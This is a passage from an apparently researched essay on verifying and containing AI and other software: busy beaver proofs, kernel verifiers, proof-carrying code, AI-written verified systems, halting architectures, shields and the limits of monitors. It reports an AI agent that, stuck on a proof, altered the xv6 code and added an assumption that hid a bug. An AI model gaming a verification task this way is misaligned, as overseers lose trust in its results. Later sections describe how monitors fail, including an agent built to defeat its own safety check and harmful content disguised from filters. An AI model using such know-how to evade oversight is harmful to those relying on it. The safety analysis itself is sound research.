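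Alfonseca and colleagues used this problem to illustrate how hard containment would be in practice. When they wrote, the value for five states was unknown, and about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. Because these machines are much simpler than everyday AI software, they thought it reasonable to expect that judging a superintelligent machine would be harder still. They noted that people may be able to solve the problem for any given number of states, n, although the algorithm needed must become more complex as n grows.

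Others had been more pessimistic. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107 in 1983, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove S(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof of that value. The proof was produced by bbchallenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 and whose contributors mostly have no academic affiliation. A contributor known only as mxdys released the proof in Coq in the spring of 2024.

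The table of a five-state machine has ten entries with 21 options each, which makes 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. The proof avoids checking most of them individually by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when the machine reaches it. For example, if the first entry makes the machine leave the square blank, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will move right over blank squares forever, whatever the other nine entries are. This one case covers 21^9 tables, about 794 billion. The proof also checks only one machine from each group that differ only in the names of their states or are mirror images of each other. This left 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 stop and 133,005,895 run forever.

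The collaboration wrote programs called deciders to sort the machines. A decider examines a machine and returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", so it resembles a sound verifier that may return "cannot tell". The Coq proof shows that each decider's definite answers are correct, then runs the deciders one after another.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Detecting a loop, or an early stop | 175,373,810 |
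| Invariants about short blocks of symbols | 6,005,142 |
| Invariants about repeated words | 6,577 |
| Invariants in the form of finite automata | 23 |
| Invariants in the form of weighted automata | 17 |
| Running the machine until it stops | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine with an existing proof | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

Loop detection settles nearly 97% of the machines. It catches machines that return to an earlier configuration and machines that keep reproducing the same pattern further along the tape.

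The methods based on invariants rely on the argument used for the pump controller. They look for a set of configurations that includes the blank tape but no configuration in which the machine stops, and that no step leads out of. As with an interval, the set usually includes many configurations that never occur. Blanchard and colleagues describe the approach as abstract interpretation. One decider tracks only which short blocks of neighbouring symbols can appear on the tape.

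Harder machines need more expressive sets. A finite automaton uses a fixed amount of memory to read a tape one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. A weighted automaton also keeps a running count, so it can recognise a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones, which a plain finite automaton can't. For these methods, the Coq proof contains 40 automata that contributors found beforehand and only checks that they work, which can be easy even when finding them took months.

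Thirteen machines escaped all the deciders. Ten of them belong to two families of similar machines. Five keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed relation and would stop if the relation ever failed. The other five maintain two binary counters and would stop if one of them overflowed at the wrong moment. The remaining three each needed an argument of their own:

- **Skelet #1** does enter a loop, but only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and the loop is more than 8 billion steps long.
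- **Skelet #10** runs two counters that count in Fibonacci numbers, and would stop if they ever got out of step.
- **Skelet #17** transforms a growing list of numbers in a complicated way. It was the last to fall, and its proof takes up almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

The names refer to Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet. The "about 40" that Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned came from his 2003 list of 43 unsolved machines.

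Anyone can check the whole proof in about 45 minutes on a computer with 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to inspect only the 121-line file containing the theorem's statement and definitions. Coq could have a fault, as Yampolskiy's argument about chains of verifiers would suggest, but a second system has now checked the result. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on busy beaver research, Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, another proof language. The translation was complete on 25 July 2026.

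The example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose therefore now supports CSER's position. People have proved whether each of these machines stops, although nobody designed the machines to be easy to understand. But the proof covers only a blank starting tape. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, no algorithm can tell for every starting tape whether that machine will stop.

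### Six states and the Antihydra

The same pruning leaves about 33 billion six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki, the collaboration's wiki, keeps a count of those still undecided, treating machines with equivalent behaviour as one. The count was 1,618 in October 2025, 797 on 30 September 2026 and 608 on 30 October 2026. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to the increasing use of AI solvers. By 9 October, contributors had also used GPT-6 and an AI system called Aristotle to prove 22 of the last 59 undecided machines with two states and five symbols.

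Adding a sixth state makes the work much harder. The five-state proof needed 13 individual arguments, whereas contributors had already written about 2,000 for six-state machines when the count stood at 1,214. Even machines that stop can be hard to analyze. The current record holder runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. No computer could ever run it to the end, so its discoverers had to prove that it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues predicted this growth in difficulty.

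The best-known undecided machine is the Antihydra. Its table has only twelve entries, one of them blank, and contributors worked out in 2024 that it carries out a simple calculation. Start with 8, and keep adding half of the number to itself, rounding the half down. Keep a counter as well, starting from 0. Each even number in the sequence adds 2 to the counter, and each odd number takes away 1. The machine stops if the counter ever reaches −1, which means that the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The first dozen terms are:

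| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 | 454 | 681 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even | even | even | odd | even | even | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| Counter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

Eight of these numbers are even and four are odd. For the machine to stop without reaching another even number, the next 13 terms would all have to be odd.

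Suppose that odd and even numbers turned up at random, like heads and tails. Let P(n) be the probability that the counter ever reaches −1 from n. The next term is equally likely to lower the counter by 1 or raise it by 2, so

P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2).

Substituting P(n) = x^(n+1) gives x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. On the random model, the probability of ever stopping from a counter of 12 is therefore 0.618^13, roughly 1 in 520. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, people have followed the sequence for 2^38 terms, about 275 billion, and by then the counter exceeds 2^37. From there, the model's probability that the machine will ever stop has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

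Nobody had turned this into a proof by October 2026. The sequence isn't random, since each term is determined by the one before, and a proof would have to rule out an improbable run of odd numbers at any future point. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, explains that the problem is hard in a similar way to the Collatz conjecture, although solving one isn't known to settle the other. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a bad random model can assign probability 1 to a machine stopping when mathematicians have proved that it never does.

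Suppose someone made the Antihydra run a harmful routine if it stops, as in HaltHarm. Without a new mathematical idea, a sound verifier would have to answer "cannot tell", even though the routine would almost certainly never run. Some machines are harder to predict. Contributors estimate that one six-state machine has a 2/5 chance of stopping.

CSER's claim that unpredictability takes deliberate effort is wrong if taken literally. Nobody set out to make the Antihydra difficult; people came across it while listing every possible small machine. But such machines are rare at this size (608 out of 33 billion, or about one in 50 million), and no engineer would have a use for one. The claim is much more plausible for programs that people write for a purpose and want to understand.

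### Programs that encode theorems

People can also build difficult programs on purpose, as Pérez-Acle did with Goldbach's conjecture. Similar programs exist for other well-known statements, and each stops only if it finds a counterexample.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In a 1965 dissertation, James Randels described a Turing machine with fewer than 400 states that searches for a solution. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, a catalogue of such machines, also lists a 90-state version from October 2026. For almost thirty years, nobody knew whether Randels's machine would stop. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, which also proved that the machine never stops. Studying the machine's table could not have replaced the number theory in his proof.

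A similar machine exists for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians have restated the hypothesis as a claim that a computer can test for one whole number after another. In 2016 Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear used this restatement to describe a machine with 744 states that stops only if the hypothesis is false, and Google DeepMind reduced the number to 95 in October 2026. The next month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These machines therefore run forever. Their tables are unchanged, but an honest verifier, which would have had to answer "cannot tell" until November 2026, can now answer "never stops".

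Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from a list of axioms known as ZFC. A machine can work through every possible proof from these axioms and stop if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove this. Researchers have built such a machine with 748 states, and a version by Vladimir Reshetnikov from October 2026 has only 215.

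ZFC, if consistent, therefore cannot prove the value of S(215). If it could, one could in principle run the machine for that many steps, see that it was still running, and so prove from ZFC that it never stops. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZFC cannot prove even the value of S(20).

The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, cannot prove that this program runs forever. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not provide a single program with this property. However, the proof is immediate if we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent.

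An unprovable question about one part of a program also doesn't prevent proofs about the rest of its behaviour. Suppose the drug pump receives its requests from the 215-state machine, which will request 60 units if it ever finds a contradiction. ZFC can't prove whether the machine will ever make that request. But the pump's invariant holds for every sequence of requests, so it is easy to prove that the controller would reject it.

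## The case for designing systems to be predictable

The drug pump's controller is easy to verify because its programmer built it around one test that runs before every dose. More generally, CSER recommends writing code that is more transparent and easier to verify, as many experts in formal verification do. On this view, an engineer who can't tell whether a finished program is safe should set it aside and write one whose safety follows from its design.

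The undecidability theorems allow for designing predictable systems, since a designer can ignore programs that are hard to judge as long as one of the rest does the job. But some techniques for doing this exclude useful programs or slow them down, and others take years of work.

### Languages in which every program stops

One technique is to leave troublesome instructions out of the programming language. Suppose a language has arithmetic, tests and a single kind of loop, "repeat n times", where the program fixes n before the loop begins and can't change it. Every program in this language stops, so nobody has to prove it for each one. Euclid's method can be written in this language, because b passes are always enough for the pair (a, b). Nobody knows how many passes to allow for the Collatz loop, so nobody knows how to write it this way.

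A language of this kind always leaves out some programs that would have stopped, including its own interpreter. If the language's programs are numbered, an interpreter is a program that takes two numbers, n and x, and returns the result of running program n on x. If the language contained one, we could also write a program in it that takes n, runs program n on n, and adds 1. This new program would have a number too, k. Running it on k would return the result of running program k on k, plus 1, so that result would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible.

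An AI written entirely in such a language could not simulate a universal machine, so Assumption 2 of Alfonseca and colleagues would not hold for it. Whether it could still be generally capable is a separate question.

### A verifier inside Linux

eBPF is a mechanism that lets administrators add their own programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to process network traffic. A fault there can crash the whole machine. A verifier therefore checks beforehand that each program stops on every input and uses only the memory assigned to it, and the kernel refuses any program that the verifier can't approve.

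*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the kernel rejects. The program writes a record of unknown length u at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then a second record at position u with a maximum length of 800 − u. The second record can't run past byte 800, since u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier stores the position and the length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. Those ranges allow a sum as large as 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. The simple analyser raised its false alarm about the pump controller for the same reason.

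Rejections like this regularly make extra work for programmers. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made because the verifier rejected a safe program. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's size limits. The designers of one caching system had to write seven programs instead of two. In 22 other cases, programmers reworded their code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could analyze.

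A logical bug in the verifier can also let unsafe programs into the kernel, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) points out. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that the verifier had more than doubled in size in four years and that researchers had formally verified only parts of it.

Jia and colleagues propose dropping the verifier. Programmers would write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and a timer would stop any extension that ran too long. *SafeBPF* objects that people would then have to trust Rust's compiler and libraries, about 1.6 million lines of code. Both eBPF and the Rust alternative are meant to catch honest mistakes by trusted administrators. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how well they would stop programs from an AI that might be trying to get past the check.

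### Step counters and gas

A step counter guarantees that programs stop, without restricting the language or requiring anyone to predict which programs would run forever. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum uses one for smart contracts, which are programs that users publish to hold and transfer money. Many computers repeat every run to check the result, so an endless loop would occupy all of them. To prevent this, each operation uses a set amount of a unit called gas, such as 3 for an addition, and whoever starts a program sets a maximum. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee for the gas.

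However, a counter may stop a program halfway through its work, so its safety depends on the state in which it leaves the system. Ethereum can undo a half-finished transaction, but a pump can't take back the part of a dose it has already delivered, and an aircraft's control program can't safely stop in flight.

Stopping a program at a limit also doesn't prevent it from doing harm before then. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's contract paid out money before it lowered the recipient's balance, so the recipient's program could request the same money again before the first payment had finished. The pump controller avoids this mistake by raising its total before it starts the pump. The gas limit didn't stop the theft because each transaction stayed within it.

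### Code written to be verified

Proving that a program does what it should takes much more work than proving that it stops. The best-known proof of this kind covers seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel designed to be as small as possible. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) explains that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel, so the proof doesn't have to cover them. The seL4 team wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to each request, then proved that the C code implements it.

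The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the survey puts the verification work at about 22 person-years. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C.

The work continues after the first proof, because programs change. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recounts that the seL4 team later added a way for a program to reply to another program's request, and needed about a person-year to update the proofs. He also cites a study of seL4 and other large projects, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement to be proved. Doubling the length of the statement would then quadruple the length of the proof, which is a good reason to keep the verified part small.

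CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. A fault in a compiler can turn a correct C program into incorrect machine code. CompCert comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original prescribes. Donaldson divides its 42,000 lines into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the definitions of the languages involved and 32,000 for the proof. The work took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

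These projects support CSER's claim that people can design substantial programs so that they can be verified, though for most of the history of computing this was impractical for almost everyone.

### Proofs that come with the code

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof can take ingenuity or a long search, but the user's computer only has to check it, which is mechanical because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The user doesn't have to trust the supplier, since a sound checker rejects an invalid proof.

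Two recent projects add this method to eBPF. When the verifier can't approve an operation, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches the operation and breaks the rule there. A separate program outside the kernel then looks for a proof that the formula contradicts itself. The proof for the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Most of the steps deal with details of computer arithmetic, and the rest show that the second record ends at u + (800 − u) = 800, so it could only overrun the buffer if 800 were greater than 800. Cai and colleagues report that such proofs let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

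Safety then depends on the checker being correct. Cai and colleagues examined the earlier project's checker, about 5,000 lines of C, and found 13 bugs. It accepted some kinds of proof step without checking them, and some of its rules were mathematically wrong. The researchers showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory. It keeps two counters, one for time and one for memory, which start at values proportional to the size of its input. If either runs out, Keel rejects the certificate, so nobody can stall the kernel by submitting an enormous calculation. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces. Its users still have to trust the C compiler, the definitions of computer arithmetic and the part of the eBPF verifier that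 writes the formula.

### AI systems that write verified software

Proof-carrying code lets the supplier be an AI that nobody trusts. Donaldson describes language models as tireless and fallible producers of candidate proofs. If the checker works, a false proof only wastes time.

The largest test so far concerns xv6, a small operating system that students use to learn how such systems work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify its kernel in 102 days, including the time they spent developing the method. They found 11 bugs in xv6 in the process. Their proof implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few specified error messages.

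| System | Code | Proof | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | about 200,000 lines | 20 to 22 person-years |
| CompCert | about 6,000 lines | about 32,000 lines | about 3 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines per line of code, ten times as many as the seL4 proof, partly because it covers the compiled machine code running on several processors at once. It establishes only safety properties, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy them, and it doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another.

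Other results support the same conclusion. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Guided by one researcher, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine and a proof that both the engine and the code it generates are memory-safe. The first version took about ten working days. A JavaScript engine runs whatever program it receives, so the proof covers something very close to a universal machine. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software, which involved 49,280 separate proof tasks. Supervising the agents cost a twentieth to a fortieth as much as comparable verification by hand.

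In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested proof writing in isolation. They deleted the human-written proofs from the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 then proved all 4,257 statements again in about 380 hours of computing, without expert help. Earlier systems had proved 12% to 48% of the statements in their own tests. But human experts had already chosen the Iris statements and put them in a workable order, which is a large part of the work in a new project.

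Agents did worse when they had to organise a project themselves. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave them the specifications of 43 software projects and 90 minutes to write the code and proofs for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects, and there were ten that no agent completed. The agents used older models than the one that wrote *SafeJIT*.

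In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. It then proved all 250 specifications, whereas agents that had to keep the original algorithms proved only 201. This is direct evidence for CSER's view that the choice of program determines how hard the proof is. The xv6 result partly undercuts that view, though, because xv6 was not designed for verification. If proofs become easy enough to produce, people can verify more of the software they already have.

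Maintaining proofs also takes less work now. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. One new feature took the seL4 team a person-year. Changes differ in size, so the comparison isn't fair, but the faster repairs remove much of the old objection that a proof is out of date as soon as someone edits the program.

Deciding what to prove still takes a lot of human work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to supply most of the useful abstractions themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. One agent couldn't complete a proof because of a bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the xv6 code and added an assumption that hid the problem. Near the end of the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about recovery from crashes was worthless because it assumed that the machine started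 with a fresh disk after every crash, which left nothing to recover. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that they hadn't read in full.

A proof checker can't detect an error of that kind, because the proof of the wrong statement is valid. In Philipp's project, too, the prover missed some defects that only tests and human review found. AI has reduced the work of writing proofs much more than the work of writing good specifications.

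### Building AI systems that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI itself this way. They assume somebody has written a judge function J, a program that takes an input i and an output o and returns True if the output is acceptable. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is True for every input i. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture instead of being added to a finished model.

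The proposal starts with a finite set of models and operations already proved to be aligned. If combining aligned parts always gives an aligned whole, every system engineers build from this set is aligned, whatever its size. The number of possible systems is infinite, but none would need a separate check.

The condition about combining parts is demanding. Halting meets it, because two programs that halt still halt when they run one after the other. A neural network with a fixed number of layers therefore halts, since each layer performs a fixed number of calculations. Other properties fail the condition. Suppose J accepts any output that differs from the input by at most 10. A program that adds 8 is then aligned, but running it twice adds 16, which J rejects. Melo and colleagues show that combining programs preserves halting, but they leave it to future work to identify a set of operations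 that would preserve alignment in a language model when combined.

#### The forced halt

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens until they produce one that marks the end. Nothing guarantees that they will produce that token, so operators stop the model after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues point out that this limit no longer guarantees the whole system will stop if a programmer puts the model inside an outer loop, as in an AI agent that keeps working until it judges its task complete. The outer loop then needs its own limit. They suggest a counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces the model into one of a few final states. About 32 such states would be few enough for specialists to examine each one.

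They also propose making the system want to stop, by giving it the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t until it exceeds every possible reward. They say that this mathematically guarantees a halt, but it does so only if the system really maximises U. Whether a trained system pursues the objective that people gave it is the very question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer. A counter that cuts off the power works whatever the system is pursuing.

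#### What halting makes decidable

If a model always halts and every input has exactly L bits, someone could run the model on all 2^L possible inputs and apply J to each output. Alignment is then decidable, provided that J also halts, but the check would take far too long for inputs of any useful length. With 80 bits, a computer that tested a billion inputs per second would need about 38 million years. A 100-character message at 8 bits per character has 800 bits, and the number of possible messages has 241 digits. Melo and colleagues also say that the problem becomes decidable "though intractable".

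The limit on input length is essential, although their general statements mention only halting. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program could be rewritten to test only the even number it receives as input. It would then always halt, but no finite number of tests could show it is safe on every input. Møller and Schwartzbach's undecidability result about fail states also applies to programs that always halt.

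Halting also doesn't make a system aligned. A model that gives a harmful answer and stops at once is easy to judge, but it is still misaligned. Melo and colleagues agree and call decidability a starting point for further work. The word "resolve" in their title therefore applies only to undecidability, and only for inputs of limited length.

#### The judge as a filter

Their most practical proposal is to run J on each output as the model produces it, rather than check inputs in advance. If J returns True, the system returns that output. Otherwise it returns a default output that J is known to accept for that input. As long as the model and J both halt, the combined system satisfies J on every input, whatever the model outputs, and proving this requires no understanding of the neural network.

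As a small example, Melo and colleagues describe an image classifier that should report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Training alone doesn't ensure this, but a final step that replaces any larger number with 1 and any negative number with 0 does. A realistic filter needs extra computation for every output, and returning defaults makes the system less useful. A system that always returned the default would also satisfy J.

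They compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic developed to block harmful outputs from language models. These classifiers are trained on examples, so there is no proof that they recognise every harmful output. A proved guarantee needs an exact J, and nobody has written one for most kinds of harm.

A judge that checks each output separately can also miss harm that builds up. If J accepted every dose of up to 50 units, the pump could give 40 units twice in one day. The filter has to keep a record of what has already happened, and for machines that move, it must also account for what could happen next.

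### Filters for learned controllers

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller can still keep it safe. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex one can be a neural network. The machine loses performance whenever the monitor switches earlier than necessary.

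In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a related method for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. Their method uses a shield that either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses. An algorithm computes the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make the worst possible move at every turn, and finds all the states from which the system can stay safe forever.

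For example, suppose a car is 11 metres from the edge of a cliff and driving towards it at 4 metres per second. Each second, its controller can raise or lower the speed by 1 metre per second or leave it unchanged, and the car then travels at the new speed for one second.

- **Speed up:** the car travels 5 metres and is 6 metres from the edge. Braking from 5 metres per second takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres, so it will go over.
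- **Hold the speed:** the car travels 4 metres and is 7 metres from the edge. Braking takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, so it can still stop.
- **Slow down:** the car travels 3 metres and has 8 metres left, of which it needs 3.

The shield blocks speeding up even though the car would still be 6 metres from the edge a second later, because a filter that reacted only once the car fell would be useless. It leaves the other two choices to the learner.

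In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues had an agent learn to drive a simulated car around a block. Without a shield, an agent learns to avoid walls by crashing into them. The shield overrode steering choices that would have led to a crash, so the agent could explore and improve without hitting the walls.

A shield doesn't depend on how the learner works. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the controller as a black box and stepping in only when the system would otherwise be certain to violate its specification. The work of computing a shield therefore grows with the size of the specification and the model of the environment, not the neural network. But somebody has to supply that model, and if the real car brakes less well than the modelled one, the shield may allow a speed from which the car can't stop in time.

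### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that works by watching a program and stopping it cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider, who helped define safety and liveness in 1985, proved in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. When it stops a run, it has seen only a finite beginning, and it rules out every continuation of that beginning. Any rule it enforces therefore fits the 1985 definition of a safety property.

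No monitor of this kind can enforce "the program eventually answers every request", which is a liveness property. Such a monitor also cannot enforce Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule, because the rule compares two runs and the monitor observes only one. A filter that can insert its own actions can do more, such as answering an overdue request itself.

A monitor must also detect the bad event in time with the computing power it has. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, an adversary can disguise some harmful content so that no filter with far less computing power than the AI system can detect it.

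For the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox that blocks a program's requests to open, create or delete files. They proved that any program inside it, including one that nobody has examined, leaves the kernel intact and can't alter files except through those that were already open when it started. These are safety properties, and the kernel can enforce them by checking each request. The theorem doesn't cover what the program may display on the screen, so until the next restart, what looks like a normal command prompt might be a fake that the program printed to deceive the user.

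## Why prediction without execution is a strong requirement

The theorem about the xv6 sandbox covers programs that nobody has run or even read. Alfonseca and colleagues think that judging harm requires running the program, at least in simulation. Computing their function Harm must not hurt anyone, so they infer that the function "must simulate the execution of R(D)", the run of program R on input D, in isolation from the outside world. They call such simulations of a superintelligent AI theoretically and practically impossible.

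The inference doesn't hold, because reading a program's text is also harmless. The proof about the drug pump covered every sequence of requests without simulating any doses. A proof can even succeed where simulation is infeasible, as with the six-state record holder in the busy beaver game.

Simulation would also be too weak. An operating system runs until someone switches it off, so a checker that only simulated it would never finish and so could never return FALSE. Each simulation also covers just one input. These objections don't affect Theorem 1, because its proof doesn't use the claim about simulation.

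The claim is closer to the truth for the more ambitious task of predicting everything a program will output. For many programs, nobody knows a way to do this that takes less computation than running them. For some, provably no method takes much less.

### Doing the opposite of a forecast

Strachey's proof that no perfect halting tester exists sets no time limit on the tester. Adding a time limit to the argument gives a result about programs that always stop.

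Suppose someone has written a fast forecaster F. It takes a program p and a number t, and returns the answer that p, with t as its input, will have given by step t. The forecast is "yes", "no" or "none yet", and F needs only about t/100 steps to produce it. Then anyone can write this program:

```
Contrary(t):   if F(Contrary, t) returns "yes", answer "no"
               otherwise, answer "yes"
```

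Let t be 1,000,000. F takes about 10,000 steps and the other instructions take a few more, so Contrary answers long before step 1,000,000. It answers "no" if F forecasts "yes", and "yes" if F forecasts "no" or "none yet". F is wrong in every case, so no such forecaster can exist.

A slow forecaster avoids the contradiction. Suppose F simulates p one step at a time, which takes at least t steps. At step t, Contrary is still waiting for the forecast and hasn't answered, so the correct forecast is "none yet", and F can return it a little later without being wrong. Forecasting is therefore still possible, but the argument shows that any forecaster that works for all programs must sometimes take roughly t steps to determine what happens by step t, about as many as running the program would take.

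The limit applies to the number of computational steps, not the time they take. A laboratory could run a copy of a program on a faster computer and see the result before the original reaches it, but it would still be executing the program.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. In its model, an agent is a language model that repeatedly requests that a computer run a program and then reads the result. The agent is unsafe if it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. Given any algorithm f that labels every agent safe or unsafe, Franco and Gershenson construct an agent h that runs f on its own description and then makes the label wrong, by requesting a dangerous program if f labels it safe and only a harmless one if f labels it unsafe.

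An obvious reply is that f might be meant for only a limited set of agents. Franco and Gershenson answer that deciding which agents belong to the set is "the same problem in a different coat". This is true of an algorithm that must label every agent, but a sound verifier can return "cannot tell" for h. The construction also requires h to have a copy of f and enough time to run it. Operators can try to withhold both, although a capable AI might guess how f works.

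Real agents have limited memory, and their operators usually limit how long each program may run. Franco and Gershenson show that such an agent has finitely many possible contexts, where a context is the record of inputs and results that the agent reads before each request. Like any deterministic machine with finite memory, the agent can be checked by simulating it until it stops or repeats itself, which shows whether it ever requests a program on a given list. But a context with ten entries, each with a thousand possible values, can take 10^30 forms. Franco and Gershenson report that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the checker has the agent's full description, so a method that is fast for every agent is unlikely to exist.

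### The time hierarchy theorem

Contrary defeats only one forecaster, just as Strachey's program defeats only one tester. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, gives the stronger result that there is a single program no fast method can forecast on all inputs. The theorem states that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time.

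To see how the proof works, consider a program whose input is the text of another program, q, and let n be the length of that text:

```
Reverse(q):    run q on its own text for at most n³ steps
               if q answers "yes" in that time, answer "no"
               otherwise, answer "yes"
```

Running another program takes some bookkeeping, so Reverse needs somewhat more than n³ steps, but it always stops. Suppose some program q always finishes within n³ steps and gives the same answers as Reverse. When Reverse is run on the text of q, it gets q's answer before time runs out and returns the opposite, which contradicts the assumption. So no program that always finishes within n³ steps can give the same answers as Reverse, and a shortcut could save little more than the bookkeeping.

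This still concerns a method that works for every input. Someone who cares about only a thousand inputs could run Reverse once on each and keep a table of the answers.

A related problem is to decide whether a given program stops within t steps. Running the program for t steps settles the question, and no general method is much faster. The proof adapts the one about Contrary, using a program that loops forever if the forecast is that it will stop in time. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of digits in t. Writing a trillion takes only 13 digits, and each further digit multiplies the number of steps by ten. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and the time hierarchy theorem then implies that no polynomial-time method exists. Unlike the argument from NP-hardness, this one doesn't depend on the unproved assumption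 that P differs from NP.

### Programs with a shortcut

Nobody would write Contrary or Reverse to do useful work, and many useful programs have shortcuts. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop performs about n additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result with one addition, one multiplication and one division. A program that repeatedly multiplies by 3 also has a shortcut, which is repeated squaring. Squaring 3 gives 3², squaring that gives 3⁴, and twenty squarings give 3 to the power of 1,048,576.

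Cellular automata make it easy to compare programs that have shortcuts with programs that may not. An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of black and white cells. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight colour combinations three cells can have, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

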